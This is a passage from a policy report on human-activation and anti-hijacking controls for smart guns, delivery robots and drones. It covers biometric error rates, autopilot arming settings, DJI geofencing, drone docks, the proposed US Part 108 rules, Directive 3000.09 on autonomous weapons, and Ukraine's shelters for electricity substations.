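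According to *Smart Gun Technology*, an article from the US defence information centre HDIAC, US police agencies that discussed smart guns with the Department of Homeland Security put reliability first. The article adds that a gun kept for home protection may lie untouched for years and then have to work at once. Most robots are easier to lock than guns, because a delivery robot that refuses to start delays its owner by only a few minutes. A fire brigade's drone is more like a gun, because it has to work at once in an emergency.

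### The Armatix and its watch

The German company Armatix took a different approach with its iP1, a small-calibre pistol released in 2014. The owner wore a watch with a radio chip, and the gun would fire only if the watch was within 15 inches, according to the science news service Inside Science. This check did not identify who was holding the gun, so a thief wrestling with the owner could easily be close enough to the watch to fire it.

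In 2017 a security researcher known as Plore demonstrated two attacks on the iP1. The technology site Gizmodo reports that Plore fired the gun without the watch, using about $15 worth of parts to interfere with the gun from outside. With a $20 transmitter, Plore could also jam the watch's signal so that the rightful owner couldn't fire. The first attack bypassed the code that passed between watch and gun, so a longer code would not have prevented it.

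Jamming the radio link could get a gun's owner killed, though it would only inconvenience the owner of a delivery robot. A biometric sensor on the weapon itself is an improvement on the watch because it has no radio link to jam. A robot maker that let workers start robots with a wireless badge would make jamming possible again.

### New Jersey's mandate

New Jersey tried to make smart guns compulsory before anyone sold one. The New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* (2002) required no change until the state's attorney general reported that such handguns were on the market. Three years after they became available, dealers would have to stop selling any other kind of handgun, except to the police. A smart gun counted as available once a manufacturer had supplied a production model to a dealer in New Jersey "or any other state".

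The last condition gave gun owners across the country a reason to keep smart guns out of every shop. A Maryland dealer who stocked the Armatix could, in principle, start the countdown in New Jersey. In 2014 activists boycotted shops in Maryland and California that tried to sell it, according to Smoking Gun, a site critical of the gun industry. An earlier boycott had nearly bankrupted Smith & Wesson after it agreed with the Clinton administration in 2000 to develop smart guns, among other reforms. The National Rifle Association (NRA) says it has never opposed the guns themselves, only laws that force people to buy them.

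According to the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2023), New Jersey's attorney general decided in 2014 that the iP1 did not meet the law's definition of a smart gun, because anyone could fire it while the watch was in range. The countdown therefore never began. The gun-control group Giffords notes in *Smart Guns in New Jersey* that the state never implemented the law, which was in force from 2003 to 2019.

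In July 2019 New Jersey repealed the ban on ordinary handguns. The replacement law set up a commission to write performance standards and keep a list of approved smart guns, according to the New Jersey Legislature's *Statement to Senate, No. 101* (2019). Shops must offer approved models but can still sell conventional ones, and a shop that breaks this requirement three times can lose its licence for six months. The commission has since decided that manufacturers must demonstrate reliable identity checks and protection against accidental firing, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office's *Commission establishes key benchmarks for personalized ‘smart’ handguns*.

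Biofire argues that the old mandate held the technology back. The Maryland board finds some support for this in its annual reports, which had almost nothing to describe until around the time of the repeal. But the timing is weak evidence, because Armatix launched its pistol and Kloepfer began work on his while the mandate was in force, and seven years after the repeal no major manufacturer has announced a smart gun. Buyers' doubts probably matter as much. The gun industry's trade association cites a poll in which more than 80% of Americans said they were unlikely to buy a smart gun, though Smoking Gun criticises the association for not naming the poll.

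The mandate's main fault was that the first sale of a secure product would bring it into force. If a law bans ordinary products as soon as somebody sells a secure one, people who prefer the ordinary products will try to stop that sale. China's standard for locked drones applies to every manufacturer from a fixed date, so nobody could delay it by driving one company out of business. A law on robot locks would work better if it also set a fixed date for all manufacturers.

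### Sales and independent tests

Biofire shipped its first pistols in August 2024. It claims thousands of customers but gives no exact figure, and the first batch went to investors, friends and business contacts, according to Biometric Update's *US first biometric gun to reach buyers this month*. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board approved the pistol that December by ten votes to one, according to its minutes (2024).

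By June 2026 the board knew of two competitors. Lodestar's LNK9 costs about $995 and uses a fingerprint, a PIN and Bluetooth. Lodestar recommends charging it every day. The Sentry, from Free State Firearms in Kansas, has no biometric sensor and unlocks when it detects a radio chip in a ring. The company announced in April 2026 that a sheriff's office in Texas was using the Sentry to transport prisoners. Neither company has disclosed its sales.

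Smart guns have had few independent tests. The Maryland board knows of no public evaluation since a US Justice Department review in 2013. In 2023, a reporter for the broadcaster NPR who was not a registered user tried to fire the Biofire pistol and it stayed locked, but this was one person on one occasion. A laboratory would need about 150,000 independent attempts by strangers, all rejected, to be 95% confident that a sensor admits fewer than one stranger in 50,000.

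The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2025) reports that the board asked Biofire for outside tests of the gun's software and hardware against intruders, but the company could not or would not supply them. According to Sim, Biofire has fired more than a million rounds in its own testing. That is evidence that the gun is durable, but not that it is secure.

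Several board members worried about the electronic trigger. Earlier smart guns physically blocked a moving part, while Biofire's electronics control the firing itself. A skilled owner could possibly alter the software or circuits to skip the identity check, or even to make the pistol fire automatically. The board points out that people already buy replacement circuit boards that make paintball guns fire automatically. SHOT Business repeats Biofire's assurance that the gun is impossible to modify, but there is little reason to believe such a strong claim without outside tests.

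The Armatix showed that blocking a moving part is not necessarily safer. But defeating a mechanical block usually takes work on each gun, while one person who finds a way past the software can post it online for every other owner.

The board also noticed that police can't test-fire a gun that locks them out. Detectives fire seized guns to compare the bullets with those from a crime scene. If Biofire could unlock a pistol for them, somebody else might find the same way around the lock. Repair technicians and rescue crews would ask robot makers for similar access. One master code for a whole fleet would be convenient, but a hijacker would look for it first.

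### How a biometric check makes mistakes

A biometric check begins with *enrolment*. The sensor takes one or more readings of a finger or face, and software reduces them to a *template*, a set of numbers describing the finger or face. When somebody later touches the sensor, the software compares the new reading with the template and scores their similarity. The two never match exactly, because the finger may be dry, cut, or pressed down at a different angle, so the designer must choose a *threshold*, the lowest similarity score that will open the lock.

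A low threshold leads to more *false acceptances*, in which the sensor accepts the wrong person, while a high one leads to more *false rejections*, in which it refuses the right one. The designer can reduce both only with a better sensor, software or readings. Error rates also depend heavily on conditions. In the gesture-controlled drone described earlier, the face check made far more errors on pictures taken in flight than on still images. A fingerprint reader that works well in an office may work poorly in a wet loading bay.

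Manufacturers seldom publish these rates for guns. Biofire had released none by July 2023, according to Biometric Update. The fact-checking site PolitiFact gives one for an older design that recognised a person's grip. Its inventor, Michael Recce of the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said it failed to recognise the owner no more often than an ordinary gun fails mechanically. But two or three adults in every hundred could also fire it, so a thief who passed it around forty people would probably find at least one who could.

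Biofire's gun has two sensors, and its error rates depend on whether the lock requires one match or both. Suppose each sensor wrongly accepts one stranger in 50,000 and wrongly refuses the owner 2% of the time, and that these errors are independent. If either match opens the lock, it refuses the owner only when both sensors fail, which happens 0.04% of the time, but it admits a stranger about once in 25,000 attempts. If the lock requires both matches, it admits a stranger about once in 2.5 billion attempts but refuses the owner about 4% of the time. Biofire requires only one match because its customers fear a gun that won't fire, but a robot maker could reasonably require both.

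False matches also become more likely as more people are enrolled. A robot that accepts any of fifty employees compares each finger with fifty templates, so a stranger has roughly fifty times the chance of matching one of them.

### Copies and stolen templates

False acceptance rates measure how often a sensor accepts strangers who try their own fingers. An attacker is more likely to attempt a *presentation attack*, which means showing the sensor a copy of an authorised user's fingerprint or face. People leave fingerprints on whatever they touch, including the robot, and photographs of faces are even easier to find. Biofire's face sensor measures depth, which should rule out a flat photograph, though not necessarily a good mask.

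Designers add *liveness detection*, which looks for signs that the feature belongs to a living person, such as the way skin reflects light or a face moves. Liveness detection makes its own errors, sometimes accepting a copy and sometimes rejecting a living finger. A low false acceptance rate is no evidence that it works well, because a perfect copy of the supervisor's fingerprint should match the supervisor's template however accurate the matcher is.

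The rightful owner may also have a reason to copy a fingerprint. To avoid sending a supervisor to the depot every morning, a company could, with the supervisor's help, keep an artificial fingertip beside the robots or mount one on a machine that presses it to each reader. The records would show that the supervisor had started every robot in person. Liveness detection therefore has to work against the owner as well as the hijacker, and the owner has much more time to experiment.

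Biometric templates can also be stolen, and the owner can't replace a face the way they could replace a stolen password. A stolen template may help someone copy the face or fingerprint. An attacker who has broken into the robot's software might not need a copy if the software accepts the stored data as though it had just come from the sensor.

Biofire reduces the risk by keeping the encrypted biometric records inside each gun, so stealing one gun exposes at most five people. A fleet is harder to protect if every robot has to recognise every employee. Either each robot carries the whole company's records, which would be exposed if it were stolen, or a central server holds them. An attacker who controls that server could also enrol an impostor, whose fingerprint any robot would then accept without its sensor recording an error. Biofire's rule that the owner must approve each new user at the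 gun would be worth copying, though it would be slow to apply to thousands of robots.

### Ten thousand fingerprint readers

Suppose a company fits fingerprint readers to 10,000 delivery robots, and each robot accepts one supervisor's fingerprint. The rates below are assumed to show the scale of the problem, not measured from any product.

| Event | Assumed rate | Result for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
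| A stranger tries a finger five times on every robot | 1 false acceptance in 50,000 tries | About 1 robot opens |
| The supervisor tries once on every robot | 2% false rejection | 200 robots refuse |
| An attacker tries a copied fingerprint five times on one robot | 1 success in 10 tries | 41% chance that it opens |

The stranger makes 50,000 tries and would unlock one robot on average, with about a 63% chance of unlocking at least one. This would require visiting 10,000 robots, so guessing is a poor way to hijack a fleet. If each robot accepted any of fifty employees, however, the same effort would unlock about fifty robots.

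The supervisor's 200 refusals are a bigger problem on an ordinary day. If the errors were independent, a second try would clear all but about four. But a cut finger is still cut at the second try, and a scratched sensor will refuse everybody until someone replaces it, so the same few robots may cause trouble every morning. If the company removes the readers from those robots, or lowers the threshold on all of them, the false acceptance rate it started with no longer applies.

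A copied fingerprint is much more dangerous than a guess. It works one time in ten, so the chance that it works at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. It would unlock about 4,100 of the 10,000 robots. This again assumes that the tries are independent. If a copy fails because the material is wrong, it will probably fail every time, and the true chance could be much closer to 10%. Limiting users to two tries would reduce the 41% to 19%, but it would also lock out more supervisors with cut fingers.

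All three calculations require a person to stand beside each robot, which is reassuring, but a flaw in the robots' shared software can remove that requirement. If the reader only reports a match to the robot's main computer, it has the same weakness as a start button that software reads. A hijacker who changes that software, or sends it a false "match" over the network, can start all 10,000 robots without anyone's fingerprint. Whether the sensor admits one stranger in 50,000 or one in 50 million then makes no difference. The robots are also not 10,000 independent trials, because they all run the same program.

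Gun safe makers have already sold products with such faults. In 2022 a 12-year-old boy died after he opened a Fortress safe that an adult had paired with their own fingerprint. Biometric Update's *Software in fingerprint biometric gun safe sensor fails* attributes the recall that followed to faulty programming and cites 39 reports of failed locks. The boy did not have to copy a fingerprint or happen to resemble the adult. American Rifleman's *120,000 Biometric Gun Safes Recalled* reports later recalls of about 120,500 biometric safes from several brands, and SGI's *CPSC Recall* (2026) reports a July 2026 recall of another 9,100 whose locks unauthorised people could open. The Biofire pistol appears not to have been recalled, but with so few sold and no outside tests, a fault could easily remain hidden.

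A robot maker can limit the damage by giving the fingerprint reader its own small processor, which has no network connection and directly closes a switch in the power path. The processor's program might still contain a mistake as bad as the one in the safes, but the hijacker would have to send somebody to every robot to exploit it.

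## Small drones: arming switches, geofences and automatic docks

A hobbyist has to plug in a battery and arm the motors before a small drone can take off. A remote hijacker can't plug in a battery, so that step protects an idle drone well. Arming protects it much less, because on most drones it is only a software command.

### From battery to take-off

Plugging in the battery activates the drone by starting its *autopilot*, a small computer that keeps the aircraft level and can fly it along a route. Many hobbyists, researchers and companies use one of two free, open-source autopilot programs, ArduPilot and PX4. Their public manuals describe the steps a person performs.

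The drone is disarmed when it powers up, and its propellers stay still. According to PX4's *Arm, Disarm, Prearm Configuration*, the autopilot checks ten times a second whether the drone is fit to fly. It blocks arming if, for instance, a sensor reports an error or the drone needs a satellite position and doesn't have one. Once the checks pass, it waits for an arming command. By default, the pilot gives this command by holding the controller's sticks in set positions for one second. A *ground station*, a computer that sends the drone its routes and commands, can also arm it by sending a message.

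With these default settings, nobody has to touch the drone after plugging in the battery. An owner can add another step with a *safety switch*, a button on the aircraft. ArduPilot's *Safety Switch* explains that the motors normally can't run until somebody presses the button. A blinking light means the drone is still in its safe state, and a steady light means the motors will turn once the drone is armed. The button protects people near the propellers from an accidental start, but it could also hinder a hijacker who isn't there to press it.

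PX4's settings determine whether a person must press the button. One setting accepts either the button or a message from the ground station, so software can take the person's place. Another ignores the button and accepts only the message. A third accepts only the physical button, which is the closest PX4 comes to a human-activation control. Under that setting, a hijacker who could send the drone commands but not change its settings would need somebody beside it to press the button.

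One press of the safety switch can allow many flights, however. PX4 disarms a drone two seconds after it lands, or after ten seconds if it doesn't take off, but by default the safety switch stays released, so the next flight needs only an arming command. This hardly matters on a hobby drone, whose battery may be flat after half an hour. But a drone that stays on while it recharges could fly for weeks on one press, unless its owner has set PX4 to require a new press after every flight.

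### Changing the settings or the firmware

The safety switch sends a signal to the autopilot instead of directly cutting power, so it has the same weakness as a start button that a robot's computer reads.

ArduPilot has a setting that turns off the safety-switch requirement because many drones have no such switch and would otherwise never fly. PX4 can arm a drone automatically at start-up, at least five seconds after the power comes on, and its manual warns that the motors may then spin without any action by the operator. With this setting, plugging in the battery is the only step that needs a person. A hijacker who gained the owner's access to the settings could turn it on without going near the drone.

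Locking the settings would not be enough, because the owner can also replace the firmware. Anyone may change the code of an open-source autopilot and install a version that never checks the button. Some boards have a second processor that passes signals to the motors, but ArduPilot supplies that processor's firmware too, so it isn't an independent safeguard.

A manufacturer could build a drone that accepts only firmware with a valid digital signature. This would keep out many remote hijackers. It would also take away the freedom that people choose open-source autopilots for, and those people could buy an unlocked board instead.

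A removable plug between the battery and the motor controllers would keep the motors from running until a person inserted it. The autopilot could still start, find its position and load a route without the plug. But the owner could leave the plug in permanently, as staff at Petro Rabigh left the keys on their safety controllers in the PROGRAM position.

### From blocked zones to warnings

Once a drone is flying, the main limit on where it goes may be a *geofence*, a software boundary it is not meant to cross. DJI, the Chinese company whose vacuum cleaners Azdoufal accidentally gained access to, introduced geofencing on its drones in 2013. Fortune (2015) described a version that compared the drone's satellite position with a map of no-fly zones and kept the drone out of them. Users with verified accounts could temporarily unlock some of the zones themselves.

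On 13 January 2025 DJI stopped blocking flights in its no-fly zones in the United States. The zones had included nuclear power plants, airports and wildfires, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DJI's apps now label the zones "enhanced warning zones" and alert the pilot, who can fly on. DJI (2025) said it had created the geofence voluntarily, when there were few formal rules, to prevent people from entering restricted airspace by mistake, and argued that the operator bears the final responsibility. The company had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

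The new system is designed for owners who want to obey the law and only need to know where the boundary is. That probably describes most owners, and people with permission to fly near an airport no longer have to ask DJI to unlock their drones. But a warning only works if someone reads and heeds it. If a hijacker took control of thousands of DJI drones through a server, the warnings might appear on their owners' phones or not at all, and either way they would not stop the drones.

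The old geofence would have been harder for that hijacker to get past than a warning, even though DJI never meant it to stop hijackers. Each drone would have stayed out of the zone until the hijacker unlocked the zone through a verified account, changed the drone's software or made the drone miscalculate its position.

It is unclear how well the blocks worked, even against ordinary pilots. The National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, when DJI still had its geofence, compared with a dozen in 2017, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. The figures show that a voluntary geofence from one manufacturer did not keep drones away from stadiums, but not that the geofence failed, because the league may have become better at detecting drones and some of them probably came from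 other manufacturers.

### Remote ID

DJI pointed out that the authorities can now also enforce the rules using *Remote ID*, a radio signal that gives a drone's identifying number, its position and that of its controller or take-off point. US rules require it on most drones. A police officer with a suitable receiver can use it to find the pilot or look up the registered owner.

This measure works by deterrence, so it assumes that the owner has registered the drone honestly, leaves the transmitter on and fears a penalty. None of that applies to a hijacker. The hijacked drone would broadcast its number as usual and lead the police to an innocent owner, while the hijacker could be in another country. The signal could still warn a power station that drones were approaching, unless the hijacker had turned it off.

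The PX4 autopilot won't arm if the drone has a Remote ID unit that isn't working properly, which makes Remote ID a kind of interlock. But this check runs in the same firmware as the safety switch, so someone who can replace the firmware can remove both.

### Docks

A *drone dock* is a weatherproof station where a drone lands, recharges and waits for its next flight. A computer can launch the drone from the dock without anyone plugging in a battery, pressing a safety switch or being nearby.

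Police and fire departments like docks because drones can launch from them quickly. Sterling Heights, Michigan, launches drones from three docks in as little as 20 seconds, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). The drones have helped police find fleeing suspects, and they let firefighters see a scene before sending equipment. DroneXL's *Forsyth County Sheriff Builds First U.S. A2Z AirDock Drone Network* (2026) reports that a North Carolina sheriff's office has three docks, which the manufacturer says together cover up to 200 square miles.

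If those three areas didn't overlap, each dock would serve a circle with a radius of about 4.6 miles. An officer who had to drive a few miles to press a button on the drone might as well drive to the emergency. Requiring a person at every launch would therefore remove the reason for having these programmes, as well as making them more expensive.

A dock with a locking lid could still provide some physical protection, because a drone can't leave a closed box, whatever its software does. A dispatcher could open the lid remotely after approving the flight. The lid would need its own controller and its own connection to the dispatcher, because if the server that sends the drone its route could also open the lid, a hijacker that took over the server could launch the drone.

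### How common automated flights are

By February 2026 more than 1,000 American public safety agencies had received federal waivers for automated drone operations, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026), a republished article by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. The article also reports 976 waivers granted between 2018 and April 2025. A waiver only permits an agency to start, so fewer agencies probably have drones waiting in docks.

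Companies use such waivers too. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the industry's trade association, AUVSI, reports more than 657 active waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight in mid-2025, 88% more than a year before. Each waiver may cover one drone or many, so these figures don't show how many aircraft are involved. But the FAA's *Drone Integration Concept of Operations* (2025) reports more than 800,000 registered drones in the United States, and most of them almost certainly still need a person to change the battery.

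Drones that can launch from automatic docks without a person are more attractive to a hijacker because they are charged, connected to a network and ready to leave at any hour, while a hobbyist's drone is usually packed away in a bag.

### The proposed US rules

Most commercial drone pilots in the United States must keep the aircraft in sight, or have observers who do, unless they have an FAA waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed new rules, known as Part 108, that would make flights beyond the operator's sight routine. A presidential order set a deadline of 1 February 2026 for the final version, but that date passed without a rule, according to DroneXL (2026). On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the White House had been reviewing the final text since July and that Congress had set a deadline of 7 December.

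The delay has little to do with human control. The most disputed part of the proposal would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones.

The proposal would not only allow automation but also rule out designs that rely on manual flying with a stick or throttle, according to the FAA explanation quoted in DroneXL (2025). A *flight coordinator* would watch the flight and could give simple commands, such as a change of height, speed or heading. An *operations supervisor* would be responsible for the safety of the whole operation. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. Some drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load.

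It is less clear whether anyone would have to watch every flight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists a flight coordinator as required for the larger, riskier operations that need a certificate. DroneXL reads the full proposal as requiring a coordinator only if the manufacturer's instructions call for one. If that is right, the FAA could approve a drone that flies with no human monitoring it.

The FAA received more than 3,000 comments. According to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), a law firm's summary, many operators objected that the ban on manual control would remove human intervention as a safety backstop. Their argument is good for malfunctions, since a skilled pilot can sometimes save a drone when its route-following software goes wrong. It is weaker for hijacking, because a pilot's stick movements reach the drone over a radio or internet link and pass through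 its software. A hijacker may control either the link or the software, and the pilot's commands would then have no effect.

The proposal would use fingerprints only for background checks. Coordinators, supervisors and some other staff might have to give their fingerprints so that the government could look for a criminal record. This would make it harder for a known criminal to get a job at a drone company, but it would not show who launched a particular drone, or whether a person launched it at all.

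Other parts of the proposal would do more against hijacking. Operators would have to control access to their launch sites, protect their networks and report any security breach that caused them to lose control of a drone. They would also record the name of the person assigned to each flight. The protection would depend on each company's security, because the rules would not require any step that a hijacker on the network couldn't perform.

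### Twenty drones and one coordinator

A coordinator could also supervise several drones at once. The FAA says it would consider such requests case by case.

A coordinator who divides her attention equally among twenty drones can give each one three seconds a minute. That may be enough when one drone has a weak battery and an alarm alerts her. But a hijacker who controls the server can divert all twenty at once. If she needs ten seconds to notice what each drone is doing and order it to land, the last one will have flown for 200 seconds. At 15 metres per second, it will be three kilometres off its route.

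A single command to land the whole fleet would be much quicker, provided it reached the drones by a route the hijacker didn't control. Like any remote stop command, it could also be misused to ground the fleet.

### Why jamming rewards drones that fly themselves

Police departments fly drones without a person beside them to save time. Armies in Ukraine have a stronger reason to rely less on a person, because the enemy keeps cutting the connection between operator and drone.

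The pilot of a small attack drone usually steers it by radio while watching live video sent back the same way. *Jamming* means transmitting so much noise on the same frequencies that the receiver can't pick out the signal. Jammers work best at close range, and defenders put them near the things they want to protect. So the pilot is most likely to lose contact with the drone in the last moments of an attack, when steering matters most.

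One way to protect a drone's control link from radio noise is to replace the radio with a thin optical fibre that unwinds behind the drone. The pilot can then keep control throughout the flight, but the drone can fly only as far as the fibre reaches, and the fibre can snag or break.

The other answer is to put the guidance on board. In the simplest version, the pilot selects a target while the video link still works, and the drone's computer then keeps that target in the centre of the camera's view and steers towards it. A person has authorised the attack but can't cancel it after the link fails, even if the target turns out to be an ambulance. A drone that can also find its own targets doesn't need the pilot after launch.

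*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's Lancet among the AI-enabled drones that armed forces have already deployed. The Lancet is a *loitering munition*, a drone that searches for a target and crashes into it. It has been widely used in Ukraine and reportedly has AI-based targeting. According to the paper, a loitering munition may switch between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that AI carries out, depending on the mission.

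This is evidence that the capability exists, but not of how often drones in Ukraine choose their own targets. Manufacturers have reason to exaggerate what their software can do, and armies have reason to keep quiet about it. "Human in the loop" is also a poor description of a weapon that can switch modes, because the same drone could need a pilot's approval for one attack and not for the next.

Autonomous targeting predates modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the late 1980s, homes in on radar transmitters by itself. Since then, the range of things a cheap drone can recognise has grown from a few kinds of radio signal to anything its makers can train software to see.

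If a drone needs a person's approval for its final attack, its designers must decide what it does when jamming cuts the link. If it aborts, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer, and if it continues, jamming disables the human-authorisation control. Nuclear planners faced the same always/never conflict, but for drones it comes up on every flight near a jammer. An army that is losing drones every day will be under pressure to choose "always" and let them attack without approval.

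The human steps before take-off are the most likely to remain. Somebody usually still has to fit a battery and an explosive charge to a small attack drone and then launch it. This could change with aircraft that carry swarms of drones. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also list one of these, the Chinese Jetank, which its makers have demonstrated. A ground crew could arm a whole swarm before the carrier took off, hours before anyone knew what the drones would attack.

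### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, in the version issued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" as a fixed amount of control. Contrary to a common claim, American policy doesn't require a human to approve every attack by these weapons, and the directive doesn't require a person to select each target or stay in contact with the weapon.

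A commander could therefore exercise judgement by deciding to launch. Suppose an officer sends a drone to a stretch of road where only enemy tanks are moving and lets it attack any tank it finds there in the next ten minutes. That could satisfy the directive, even though no person sees the tank before the drone hits it.

The directive does require realistic testing of the weapon. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. Some weapons are exempt, including certain human-supervised defences, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles, and the department can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

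It also calls for protection against tampering and cyberattack, which is more relevant to hijacking than the sentence on human judgement. An autonomous drone that a commander has launched carefully is still dangerous if somebody has altered its target list. But the directive is an internal policy, so the department can revise it without asking Congress, and it doesn't bind other countries.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite a definition the United States gave the United Nations, under which a lethal autonomous weapon can "identify, select, and engage targets" without further intervention by an operator. Critics complain that this could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. A treaty requiring human approval would have to specify which weapons are permitted, and each country would want its own to be among them.

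### Proving that a drone needs a human

Even if countries agreed on such a treaty, each would suspect the others of cheating. An inspector can count missiles but can't tell by looking at a drone whether it needs a human to activate it, and an army could remove that requirement with a software update.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that countries might put secure hardware in drones to prove to one another that the drones need a human in the loop "in some sense". The hardware would be similar to their main proposal for AI chips in data centres, which would put each chip and a second, secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The secure processor could produce *attestation*, which is signed evidence about the hardware, keys and software in a device. It could also stop the AI chip from breaking certain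 rules.

The idea has two versions, which offer very different assurance. In the first, the processor only reports how the drone is set up, so a country could stop reporting and change the settings at any moment, for example on the first day of a war. Aarne and Petrie think this could still be stable if both sides want the reports to continue and each can respond when the other stops. In the second, the processor enforces the rule, so the drone won't attack without approval even if its owner wants it to.

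The second version would also help against hijacking, because the processor would still block the weapon's release if a hijacker took over the drone's main software. Aarne and Petrie write that if a country's armed forces consist largely of AI systems, whoever controls those systems effectively controls the country. A government might therefore want such hardware to protect itself from a coup, even if no other government was checking.

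They call the use of this hardware in weapons "still quite speculative", and it would need several things that don't exist yet. First, somebody would have to turn a phrase like "human in the loop" into a rule that a processor can check. A processor can verify that an approval message carries a valid signature from a certain key, but not that a person read the request and agreed to it. An army could give the key to a program that approved every request within a millisecond, and the attestation would still be accurate.

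The countries would also need to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design it together, or that each side could supply its own secure processor, with the device locking itself if the two processors gave different results. International inspectors would watch the factories and take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If they examined one device in every thousand, they would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one from a compromised batch of 1,000. The chance would be less than 10% for a batch of 100, which is still enough drones to do a lot of damage.

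The hardest problem may be connecting the secure processor to the rest of the drone. In a war, an army could replace the processor with an unrestricted one. To prevent this, the motors or the weapon would have to depend on the original processor in a way that mechanics couldn't undo. Other countries would want to examine that connection, and few armies would let a rival take their newest drone apart. A data centre is easier to check because it stays in one place and inspectors can return to it, whereas armies expect to lose thousands of small drones, often with nothing left to inspect.

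### Home-built drones

None of this would apply to a home-built drone. A hobbyist can buy motors, a frame, a battery and an autopilot board, install ArduPilot or PX4, and leave out the safety switch, the geofence and the Remote ID transmitter. The law may forbid some of these choices, but no manufacturer controls what goes into the aircraft.

Hardware guarantees would miss these drones too. Aarne and Petrie aim at the most powerful AI chips, which few companies can make, and they accept that malicious people could probably still get small amounts of computing power outside the system. That is tolerable for controlling the training of the largest AI models, which takes a great many chips, but a drone needs very little computing power. An autopilot runs on a simple processor of the kind found in household appliances, and software that follows a target on video can run on a small hobby computer.

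Extending the system to every small chip would hardly help because, as Aarne and Petrie point out, it would be difficult for a chip to detect even whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

Human-activation controls can still protect the drones that companies and police departments buy in large numbers, but an attacker with a workshop or an army with a factory can build drones without these controls instead of hijacking existing ones.

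## Ukraine's substations: protecting sites from drones that no rule controls

Activation rules, geofences and RAND's keep-out zones do not stop Russia's attack drones or a terrorist's homemade drone. The owner of a likely target therefore needs defences that do not depend on restrictions in the drone itself.

Ukraine probably has more experience with such defences than any other country. Since October 2022 Russia has attacked Ukraine's electricity grid with missiles and *Shaheds*, long-range drones of Iranian design that explode on impact. Russia launched about 400 Shaheds at energy facilities during the whole winter of 2022–2023, and by autumn 2025 it was launching 400 in a night. These figures come from a former head of Ukrenergo, the state grid operator, in *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by the news outlet Business Censor.

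### Three levels of protection

A substation changes the voltage of electricity on its way from power stations to towns. It can cover several dozen hectares, far too much to roof over, so Ukraine's programme concentrates on protecting the large transformers that change the voltage. They are expensive and take months to replace.

In 2023 the authorities defined three levels of protection. Level I consists of sandbags and gabions (wire cages filled with stones or earth). Ukrenergo's head at the time explained in Ukranews' *Ukrenergo names 3 levels of protection of energy facilities from air strikes* that these protect against fragments and blast when a drone or missile lands nearby. Level II is a reinforced-concrete structure around a transformer, designed to survive a direct hit from a Shahed. Level III is a much larger permanent structure meant to survive a direct missile hit.

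Ukrenergo took responsibility for 63 substations, and a government body, the Agency for Restoration, took another 22.

### Cost and delays

Ukrenergo paid an average of about 120 million hryvnias to shelter one transformer, or a little under $3 million at the late-2025 exchange rate. The agency paid between 200 million and 500 million hryvnias, according to journalists cited by Business Censor. A parliamentary commission concluded that the agency's prices were three to four times the market level.

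The agency's 22 contracts for Level III came to 98 billion hryvnias, about five times as much as its 22 contracts for Level II. Foreign donors saw no point in paying for an untested design, and work at most sites stopped in summer 2024. By October 2025 the builders had not finished a single Level III structure. The agency had spent about 16 billion hryvnias on them in 2023 and 2025 alone, more than half of its total spending on shelters over three years. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who directs a Ukrainian energy research centre, says in Komersant's *Ukraine's energy vulnerability* that protecting a substation to Level III costs three or four times as much as the equipment inside, so it would be cheaper to buy spare transformers.

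Even Level II took years. Ukrenergo began building in the second half of 2023, and by October 2025 it had connected 44 transformers inside shelters and was still building shelters for 42 more. It blames the delays on design changes and a long disagreement with the emergency service, which ended only in August 2024, when the two agreed on a list of requirements. Ukranews reports that Ukrenergo also divided the work into two stages because equipment has to be off while builders work around it, which can leave customers without power. Kharchenko adds that everyone relaxed after the grid got through one winter almost without power cuts.

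Corruption may have caused further delays. Anti-corruption investigators have published recordings in which people discuss shelters at nuclear power stations and whether to raise the kickback from 10% to 15%.

Ukraine's Accounting Chamber (2025), the state audit office, examined the agency's work in 2023 and 2024. On average, the structures to protect against drones were less than three-quarters complete, and those to protect against missiles were less than a quarter complete. The auditors found that nobody had estimated the people, money and materials the project would need, or set targets for it. By mid-2026, the agency and its regional offices had carried out four of the auditors' recommendations and begun six others, according to the Accounting Chamber's follow-up.

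Progress since then is hard to judge. In August 2026 the energy minister, Denys Shmyhal, told parliament that builders had completed about 200 Level II structures, as Dunina (2026) reports in the magazine Focus. In November, however, Dunina reported that builders in one region had not finished any of 26 planned shelters. Both reports could be accurate, because the completed structures could all be in other regions.

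### How well the shelters worked

As of October 2025, the parliamentary commission knew of only one case in which a missile broke through a Level II shelter and destroyed the transformer. Russian strikes destroyed several other transformers in late 2024 at sites with unfinished shelters. The head of the Agency for Restoration says its shelters have withstood strikes at more than 14 substations. Kharchenko visited a protected site that six Shaheds had attacked overnight and found it still operating in the morning. Shmyhal says in UNN's *Almost all substations in Ukraine have received 2nd level protection* that a shelter can withstand up to 20 hits.

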